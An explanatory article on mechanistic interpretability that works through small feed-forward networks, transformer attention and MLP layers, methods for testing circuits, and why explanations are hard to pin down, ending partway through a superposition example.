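# How feed-forward and transformer networks reach decisions, and why mechanistic interpretability cannot yet fully explain them

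## How does a network turn an input into a decision?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computation its weights perform. A neural network is a program made almost entirely of numbers. It takes numbers as input, multiplies and adds them through a series of layers, and outputs numbers. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect all its numbers and rerun every step, but the steps do not come with an explanation that a person can follow. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares producing such an explanation to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

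Researchers have explained some tiny networks almost completely. They have explained only fragments of the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, although the basic operations in those models are not much more complicated than those in a network with two neurons.

### A network small enough to work by hand

In a feed-forward network, information passes from input to output once, layer by layer, with no loops. Its building block is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight for that input, adds up the results, adds one more number, the bias, and puts the total through a fixed non-linear function. What comes out is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

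ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A good first task is exclusive-or, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron with a simple threshold cannot do this. Suppose the neuron outputs 1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. To get (0, 0) right, b must be zero or less. To get (1, 0) and (0, 1) right, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be above zero, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is above zero too. Since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large, so the neuron wrongly outputs 1 on (1, 1).

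Two neurons in a middle, or "hidden", layer are enough. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, walk through a solution that they take from an earlier textbook:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

All the weights into the hidden neurons are 1, the biases are 0 and −1, and the output weights are 1 and −2.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y = h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
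| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The activation h₁ equals the number of inputs that are on. The activation h₂ is zero unless both are on, and in that case the output weight of −2 cancels the count. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the hidden layer maps the two different inputs in the middle rows to the same pair of activations, which lets a single straight line separate the 1s from the 0s. Knowing this mechanism also lets us predict the output for inputs that are not in the table. Given (2, 1), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 2, and the output is −1.

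### Who chooses the weights

A person picked the weights in that example, but in practice training finds them. The designer decides how many layers and neurons the network has, supplies examples, and defines a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The weights start random. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats these steps many times.

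The designer of a network has to find only the right general family of functions, and training then finds the exact function. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, counts this as an advantage, but it also makes the trained network harder to understand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

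Exclusive-or is already enough to see the problem. Here is another network with two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

This network computes the absolute difference between its inputs. Both networks give the right answer in all four cases, but on (2, 1) this one outputs 1 and the first outputs −1. Training on the four cases could produce either network, and testing on those cases could not distinguish them. Barez and colleagues make the same point about large models, where two can behave identically on a benchmark while one relies on a sound general rule and the other on a brittle shortcut.

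Most networks have more than one output. A classifier, such as a network that names the object in a photograph, has one for each class. These outputs are scores called logits, and a lecture in the University of Washington's *Neural Networks* defines the classifier's decision as the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the logits 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become probabilities of about 0.055, 0.09, 0.007, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01, so the decision is the fifth class. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so explaining a classifier's decision means explaining how one logit came to be higher than the rest.

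### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Before a transformer processes text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. In a draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) ask how likely "fish" is to follow "Thanks for all the". The model makes its prediction at the last position, so the token to trace through the network is "the".

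The model uses each token's number in the vocabulary (2224 for "the" in one illustration) to look up a row of a large table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the original transformer and sometimes tens of thousands in large models. In the simplest designs, the model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. At this stage, the vector for "the" contains no information about other tokens in the text, such as "Thanks" or "all".

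This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later layer adds its output. The model is a stack of blocks, 12 in the smallest version of GPT-3 and 96 in the largest, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Each layer takes the current vector, rescales it to keep the numbers in a steady range (a step called "layer norm"), computes something from it and adds the result back to the stream. A later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

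Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Two sentences from Jurafsky and Martin show why attention is needed: "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", and the same sentence ending in "too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, so no fixed vector for "it" could represent both meanings.

An attention layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) interprets the query as the information wanted at a position, the key as the kind of information on offer there, and the value as the content itself. For position i, the head then computes

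score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d
αᵢⱼ = softmax of the scores over all j up to i
output at i = (Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ) W

Here the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, d is the length of a key, and W is a fourth learned matrix that brings the result back to the length of the stream. The sum excludes later positions because otherwise the model could use the next word instead of predicting it.

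In an invented example, a head at the token "the" gives the four words of "Thanks for all the" scores of 0, 1, 3 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.04, 0.11, 0.81 and 0.04, so what the head adds to the stream at "the" comes mostly from "all". Elhage and colleagues observed that a head's computation has two separable parts. The queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and the value matrix and W determine what information the head moves from them, whichever positions those are.

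The MLP layer comes next. It applies the same weights at every position but processes each position separately, so at "the" it can use only what is already in the stream there, including what the attention heads have just added.

After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector at "the" by the unembedding matrix to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A rule outside the network then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random, weighted by the probabilities. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

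A language model's "decision" here means its choice of one token from many thousands, and an answer of a few paragraphs is a chain of hundreds of these decisions. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for tracing a model's computation deal with a single token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to analyse.

One property of this design has been a great help to researchers. Because every layer only adds to the stream, the final vector is a plain sum:

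final vector = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

Multiplying a sum by the unembedding matrix gives a sum of separate contributions, so a researcher can calculate how much each part raised or lowered the logit for "fish". The embedding also contributes directly, by a route that skips every layer. Elhage and colleagues found that this route tends to capture simple word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". But the contributions depend on one another, because the last layer norm rescales the whole sum by an amount that depends on all of it, and each layer computes its contribution from what earlier layers have added. A list of contributions also doesn't explain why each part raised or lowered the logit.

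### What a single neuron adds

The MLP layer of the original transformer has one hidden layer of neurons, like the exclusive-or network. If x is the rescaled stream vector, the layer computes

MLP(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Written out neuron by neuron, this is

aᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)
MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b₂

where wᵢ is a row of W₁, bᵢ an entry of b₁ and vᵢ a column of W₂. The vector vᵢ does not depend on the input. Once training is over it stays the same for every text the model will ever process, and only the activation aᵢ varies. Each neuron, in other words, adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, in a larger or smaller amount.

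Many current models use a somewhat different neuron, known as SwiGLU. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that have adopted it, and Google's Gemma models use a close relative. A SwiGLU neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector gᵢ and a second vector uᵢ. In the version that *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) writes out, it has no biases:

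SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)
aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

SiLU is a smoothed ReLU, close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The last step is the same as before. The model multiplies the activation by the neuron's output vector and adds the product to the residual stream (*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, 2025).

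Replacing ReLU with SwiGLU changes how a neuron can be interpreted. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so one can ask which inputs turn it on. A SwiGLU neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the inputs that produce one need not resemble the inputs that produce the other. For example, if the gate value is 2 and the second value is −1.5, SiLU(2) is about 1.76 and the activation is about −2.64, so the neuron subtracts a multiple of its output vector from the stream. If the gate value is −4 instead, the activation is only about 0.11 and the neuron has little effect.

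According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers therefore outnumber those entries by about a hundred to one. There are too few entries for each neuron to have its own, so the neurons' outputs have to share the stream "in superposition", along overlapping directions.

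The word "feed-forward" has two uses in this literature. Sometimes it means a complete network such as the exclusive-or one. Elsewhere, Jurafsky and Martin included, "feedforward layer" is the name for the part of a transformer block that others call the MLP, from "multi-layer perceptron". It avoids confusion to keep "feed-forward network" for a network that stands alone and "MLP layer" for the part inside a transformer. (A transformer has no loops either while it computes a single prediction. The loop appears only when the chosen token goes back in as input.)

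### Features, circuits and two kinds of experiment

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activation space. For example, a model might derive the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" from the token "dog" (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*). Barez and colleagues also require the representation to have a causal effect on what the model does. In the first exclusive-or network, h₂ represents "both inputs are on", which is a feature in this stricter sense.

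A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. A well-known example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Elhage and colleagues found it in small transformers. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with a passage that mentions "Mr Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Mr D" again. At the position of "urs", one attention head records that the previous token was "D". At the second "D", a head in a later layer matches the current token to that record and raises the logit for "urs".

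Two experiments test claims of this kind. Ablation removes a part by setting its output to zero or to an average, to see what changes. If h₂ is set to zero in the first exclusive-or network, three of the four answers stay correct and the output for (1, 1) becomes 2, as expected if h₂ handles that case. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. The same network outputs 0 for (0, 0), but if h₁ is replaced with its value from the run on (0, 1), the output becomes 1, so changing h₁ alone is enough to produce the whole difference between the two outputs. Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic only if it includes interventions like these, because finding information inside a network does not establish that the network uses it.

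### How the field developed

Researchers were asking what hidden neurons represent long before language models existed. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over several hidden neurons and that single neurons can encode recognisable aspects of it. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman tracked the hidden activations of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Interest grew again once deep networks began to work well on images. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found in 2014 that the early layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, responded to edges and the deeper layers to increasingly complex patterns. Over the next two years, other groups inspected individual neurons in networks trained on text and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

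Much of this work described only single neurons. The "Circuits" programme, which Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020, treated an image model as a set of understandable features joined by understandable algorithms. The name "mechanistic interpretability" comes from this period. According to Rai and colleagues, it was meant to distinguish the work from methods that explain an output only by identifying which parts of the input mattered. Not everyone thought the distinction fair. Language researchers had been studying the insides of models for years, and some complained that the new field was rediscovering their results.

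In 2021, Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to language, using transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. They called the lack of MLP layers a major weakness and admitted that they had had much less success understanding those layers than attention. By 2023, researchers had described a circuit that a language model uses to identify who receives something in a sentence, and the algorithm that a small transformer had learned for modular arithmetic. By mid-2024, they were studying models with billions of parameters using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features. Researchers' priorities have since split. Barez and colleagues describe one camp that wants a complete causal account of a model's computation, even if that takes a lot of resources, and another that accepts partial understanding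 if it helps to monitor or steer the model.

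## What would count as a full explanation, and how is one tested?

A full explanation of a neural network would describe its mechanism completely and accurately enough to predict its behaviour, including on untested inputs. It would also have to be simpler than the network, since a copy of the weights would predict the behaviour perfectly without explaining it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this in terms of compression, where a good explanation uses regularities to describe a large set of observations more concisely. It should also be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could show it to be wrong.

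Many of the explanations that researchers have so far answer an easier question than how the network computed its output.

### Inputs, information and mechanism

Attribution methods identify which parts of the input mattered for an output. Probing identifies what information is present inside the network. A researcher trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to read a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a layer's activations. A mechanistic explanation describes the computation that turned the input into the output.

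The two exclusive-or networks from the previous section show the difference. Attribution gives the same result for both, because changing either input flips the answer in both. This result is correct, but it doesn't reveal that one network counts its inputs and the other takes their difference. If the first network had a third hidden neuron, h₃ = ReLU(x₁), with an output weight of 0, a probe could read x₁ from h₃ without error, even though h₃ would have no effect on the network's output.

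*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the long argument that attention weights caused over this distinction. The weights look like an explanation because they show how much each head draws on each earlier token, and early studies found heads with obvious linguistic roles, such as linking a verb to its object. In 2019, however, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce identical predictions. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that removing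 a token with high attention often had little effect, and that removing one with low attention sometimes mattered a lot.

The formula for an attention head makes these results less surprising, since the weights only scale the value vectors. If two positions have nearly the same value vector, moving attention from one to the other barely changes the head's output. If the head's output matrix (W in the formula) shrinks a value vector to nearly zero, the head can give that position most of its attention and still add very little to the residual stream. Beyond the first layer, the vector at a position also contains information from other positions, so a high weight on the position of "all" doesn't necessarily mean that the head is using information about the word itself.

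Kadem and Zheng credit Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter with separating plausibility, whether an explanation makes sense to people, from faithfulness, whether it matches what the model does. If a model labels a film review as negative and its attention falls on "terrible", that word is a plausible explanation for the label, but finding out whether the explanation is faithful takes an experiment. Attention weights are part of the mechanism, but they don't show what information a head moved or what later layers did with it.

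### Testing a circuit

Many of the standard tests come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, chooses the next word after text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The paper proposes a circuit of 26 attention heads that finds the names, rules out the repeated one and outputs the other. Its score is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 in the full model.

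Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model. They replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with an average and found that the score changed by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This test compares only outputs, so it doesn't show that the circuit matches the model's actual computation. They also left all the MLP layers running, so the circuit doesn't explain what those layers contribute.

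A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, and either one is enough. Each is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that includes only one is missing half the mechanism. Researchers can detect this by removing the same parts from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing how the two perform. If they remove the one circuit the explanation includes, the explanation has no parts left, but the model still performs the task as before using the other circuit.

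When Wang and colleagues removed the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the name to the output, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead. They added these backup heads to the circuit, and its score then stayed close to the full model's when they removed random sets of heads, or whole classes of them, from both. But a search for the sets whose removal produced the largest gaps found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score. A simpler circuit without the backup heads did about as well on faithfulness, so testing faithfulness alone would not have revealed that they were missing.

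A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. To test each head in their circuit, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that the effect of removing that head would show. Removing each head then changed the score by at least 1% of its original value.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict behaviour on new inputs. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Because the prediction could have failed, its success is evidence for the circuit. But they admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the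 circuit, and that they don't fully understand what goes wrong inside the model.

According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains only 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and it is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a more demanding test, in which a researcher writes down a simple algorithm and checks whether changing its variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding parts of the network. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. An obvious algorithm is

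B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0
C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

They also give a small feed-forward network for the task. In a slightly simplified version, with inputs of 0 or 1, it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) + ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

Next, we map the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. Each A corresponds to one input. B₁ corresponds to the pair h₁ and h₂, and is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they aren't. B₂ corresponds to h₃ and h₄ in the same way. C is 1 when y is 0. The two neurons in the last line have no counterpart in the algorithm, which is allowed because an abstraction can leave out detail.

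The next step is to make matched interventions on the algorithm and the network. In the input (1, 1, 0, 0), both pairs match, so B₁, B₂ and C are all 1. In a second input, (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair doesn't match, so B₁ is 0. If we run the algorithm on the first input but give B₁ its value from the second, C becomes 0. The matching intervention on the network is to run it on the first input but copy in h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 from the second. The output y becomes 1, which corresponds to C = 0 under the mapping, so the network and the algorithm agree.

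The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs and for each variable. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the algorithm and the network agree, which here is 100%.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the same task, they couldn't find any set of neurons that corresponded to B₁ or B₂. They did find the variables after rotating the space of activations, which means reading weighted combinations of neurons instead of individual neurons. A method called distributed alignment search learns the rotation by adjusting it until the interventions match as often as possible. This made causal abstraction usable on real networks, but it also meant that researchers were now fitting the mapping to the data.

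### How a good score can mislead

The result of even a simple ablation can depend on what replaces the removed activation. Suppose someone claims that the neuron h₂ is solely responsible for the first exclusive-or network's answers, and tests this by removing h₁. An output above 0.5 counts as 1, and any other output counts as 0. Replacing h₁ with zero gives the right answer in two of the four cases, or 50%. Replacing it with its average, which is 1, gives three right answers, or 75%. Drawing the replacement at random from h₁'s values on the four inputs gives 69% on average.

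The average does better because it preserves the fact that one input is typically on. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out that averaging deletes information that varies between inputs but keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of replacement partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. They list six such choices, including whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. They found that small changes often led to very different scores for published circuits.

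Later work has found the same sensitivity elsewhere. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared a strict test that keeps only the connections in a circuit with a looser, more common one that keeps every connection leaving the circuit's parts. The looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared setting neurons to zero with replacing their activations with ones from other inputs, and the two methods gave completely opposite results for the same neurons.

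Another common score applies when an explanation takes the form of a stand-in for part of the network, as a sparse autoencoder does. The researcher swaps in the stand-in and measures how much of the model's performance survives:

loss recovered = (loss with part ablated − loss with stand-in) / (loss with part ablated − original loss)

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.2 when the stand-in replaces one part and to 12 when that part is set to zero. The loss recovered is 98%, largely because the model does so badly with zeros. If replacing the part with its average raises the loss only to 4, the same stand-in recovers 90% when measured against that baseline.

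A stricter measure is how much training compute it would take to reach the same loss. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a plausible rate for language models, then a loss of 2.2 is what one would expect from a model trained with about 15% of the original compute. The stand-in that recovers 98% of the loss has therefore cost the model the benefit of most of its training. Restating the loss this way removes the arbitrary baseline, although it is still an average and could hide a complete failure on rare inputs. (Researchers have also used explanations to prove mathematically how well a network performs, but so far only for small networks.)

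With so many ways to score an explanation, it is easy to report a flattering one. Barez and colleagues complain that studies often show selected examples, leave out failures and don't compare their method with simple baselines. They propose evaluating every method on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance a method assigns to a part matches the effect of intervening on it |
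| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts account for |
| Stability | Whether the findings survive a new random seed, different settings or a rephrased prompt |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
| Human interpretability | Whether people predict or fix the model's behaviour better with the explanation than without it |

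Several benchmarks already cover parts of this list. MIB scores methods for finding circuits and causal variables on standard tasks. RAVEL tests whether a method can isolate where a model stores a given concept, SAEBench evaluates sparse autoencoders, and AxBench tests whether a method can steer a model towards a concept. They do little to measure human interpretability, the dimension closest to what people usually mean by an explanation, because studies with human subjects are slow and expensive. Barez and colleagues concede that their metrics are not the only reasonable ones and that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary.

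### One small network, thousands of explanations

Even with better scoring, several different explanations can all score perfectly. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Researchers have borrowed the word to ask whether a network has only one valid explanation.

The two exclusive-or networks behave identically but use different mechanisms, which in this case we can tell apart by looking at their hidden neurons. The counting network implements "at least one input is on, and not both", with one hidden neuron for each condition. The difference network can't be doing that, because its hidden activations are the same, all zero, whether both inputs are off or both are on.

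Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that hope on a trained exclusive-or network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, and 85 of these got every answer right on their own. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total. They also started from only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

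The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and none of the networks had exactly one.

An exclusive-or task is an extreme case because it has only four distinct inputs (apart from some random noise), and many labels can agree on four inputs. Méloux and colleagues found that training the same network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four operations. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't confined to logic gates.

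Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run the search repeatedly and compare the circuits it finds. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for a simple copying task in five models from the open Pythia family, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They varied how common the words in the prompts were and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one kind of word also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the search picks one of many equivalent descriptions of a single mechanism. When they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, the same procedure did detect the difference.

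That result is reassuring, but it may not hold generally. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that were not interchangeable, even though each came from a defensible choice of analysis. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that alternative circuits are more common when the model has low confidence in its answer.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Flexible mappings cause a separate problem for causal abstraction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it.

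The main condition is that every layer keeps all inputs distinct. If it does, the activations at a layer identify the input uniquely. A powerful enough mapping can then look up which input it is dealing with, work out what the algorithm would do, and choose activations that make the rest of the network produce that answer. The mapping does the work, and the network gets the credit. (The difference network above is safe from this, because its hidden layer merges two of the inputs.)

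Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They took the task with Mary and John and tried to match a simple algorithm for it to Pythia models, using a neural network as the mapping. They got a perfect match in untrained models with random weights. Even after training, only the two largest models learned the task. An explanation can therefore get a perfect score on this test even if the model can't do what the explanation describes.

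The proof guarantees only that a mapping exists, and finding one is harder. One algorithm that should have fitted a small feed-forward network never scored much above 50%, probably because the mapping network was too small. More importantly, Sutter and colleagues' mappings failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training.

### Narrower mappings, or several explanations

One reply is to restrict the mappings. Most researchers allow only linear ones, such as rotations, which are too simple to carry out the algorithm themselves. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the score with linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most powerful mappings scored near 100% throughout. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts the mappings slightly further, to linear ones that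 never lengthen the vectors they act on.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions makes sense only if networks store their variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that was stored non-linearly, but there is a clear case in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Sutter and colleagues also lean towards linear mappings, but say they can't formally justify the preference. Even a linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the mapping had learned part of the task itself.

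Méloux and colleagues discuss whether there needs to be a single explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying quantities but give identical predictions. If an engineer wants to control one behaviour, any explanation that allows this may be good enough. For those who do want a single answer, choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out in their experiments. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out.

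The comparison with physics holds only as long as the explanations agree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that explanations which fit the same observations equally well can make arbitrarily different predictions about new ones. If two explanations of a model agree on every test sentence but disagree on a new one, at most one is right, and someone relying on either explanation for safety needs to know whether it is correct.

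Geiger and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some mapping exists between the two, even a contrived one, because that mapping lets someone control the network. But they deny that every such mapping gives a good explanation. Besides understanding behaviour they have already seen, people usually also want to know what the model will do with unfamiliar inputs or after more training, and a mapping that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to help with that. There is some evidence that better mappings help. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which variables located with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would get new versions of a task right, such as judging whether a price falls between two numbers when the currency changes.

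## Why is knowing every weight not enough?

Anyone can download an open model such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and read every weight, but several separate obstacles prevent a full explanation of how it reaches decisions. The evidence for some of these obstacles is much stronger than for others.

### Parts that interact

If every neuron's effect were independent of the rest, size would be only an inconvenience. A researcher could remove the neurons one at a time, and n tests would cover n neurons. This works for the hidden neurons of the first exclusive-or network, because its output is a plain weighted sum of their activations. It can fail once a later layer applies a non-linear function to what earlier neurons produced. Take two neurons, a and b, which both have an activation of 1, and the output

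y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

With both neurons in place, y is 2 − 1 = 1. Removing only a gives 1 − 0 = 1, and so does removing only b. Removing both gives 0. Testing one neuron at a time would suggest that neither matters, although together they determine the whole output.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for this. The effect of removing a set of parts is the sum of each part's own effect, plus a term for every pair, every group of three, and so on. In the example, each neuron's own effect is 0 and the term for the pair is 1. With n parts there are 2ⁿ − 1 terms, one for each non-empty subset.

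Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each of its MLP layers is split into many experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the chosen experts in one layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Those neurons form about 8.4 million pairs, 11 billion groups of three and 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ subsets, a number with more than 1,200 digits. These counts are for one layer and one token, and the router may choose different experts for the next token.

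Most of these neurons do little on any given token. In an experiment that inneratom-ai describes, keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 raised the model's loss by 2.9%. But 320 neurons still have about 10⁹⁶ subsets, and the strongest 320 vary from token to token. Larger models also need more neurons per token, with the largest Gemma 3 model needing about twenty times as many as the smallest.

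Researchers use search methods that skip most subsets. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines how far such methods can go in multi-layer perceptrons, the kind of network inside each transformer block. One problem it analyses is finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output on a given input. This problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved it quickly for every network would also quickly solve many scheduling and routing problems. Nobody knows a fast method for those problems, and there probably isn't one.

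Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit can require testing every possible input, and a network that takes only 100 on-off values has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. Many of the problems remain hard in shallow networks, and for many, no fast method can guarantee an answer close to the best one.

These worst-case results prove that no fast method can find the circuits in every network, assuming that P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists do. But trained networks could have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Similarly, programs routinely solve large scheduling problems even though scheduling is NP-hard in general.

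A less ambitious goal can also make the problem easy. Adolfi and colleagues show how to quickly find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change it. Removing neurons in any fixed order eventually changes the output, and the circuit just before the change is quasi-minimal. A search that repeatedly halves the range where the change must lie needs only about a dozen tests for 4,096 neurons. However, the circuit it finds may still include thousands of unnecessary neurons.

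### More features than dimensions

All of this assumes that neurons are the right parts to search over. According to the superposition hypothesis, they often aren't, because a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

Suppose a layer has room for two numbers but has to store three features, each with a strength of zero or more. We can give the features directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

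w₁ = (1, 0)
w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores the sum h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU. Any two of the directions have a dot product of −0.5, so

estimate of x₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃)

and the other two estimates follow the same pattern.

| Features x₁, x₂, x₃ | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
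|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
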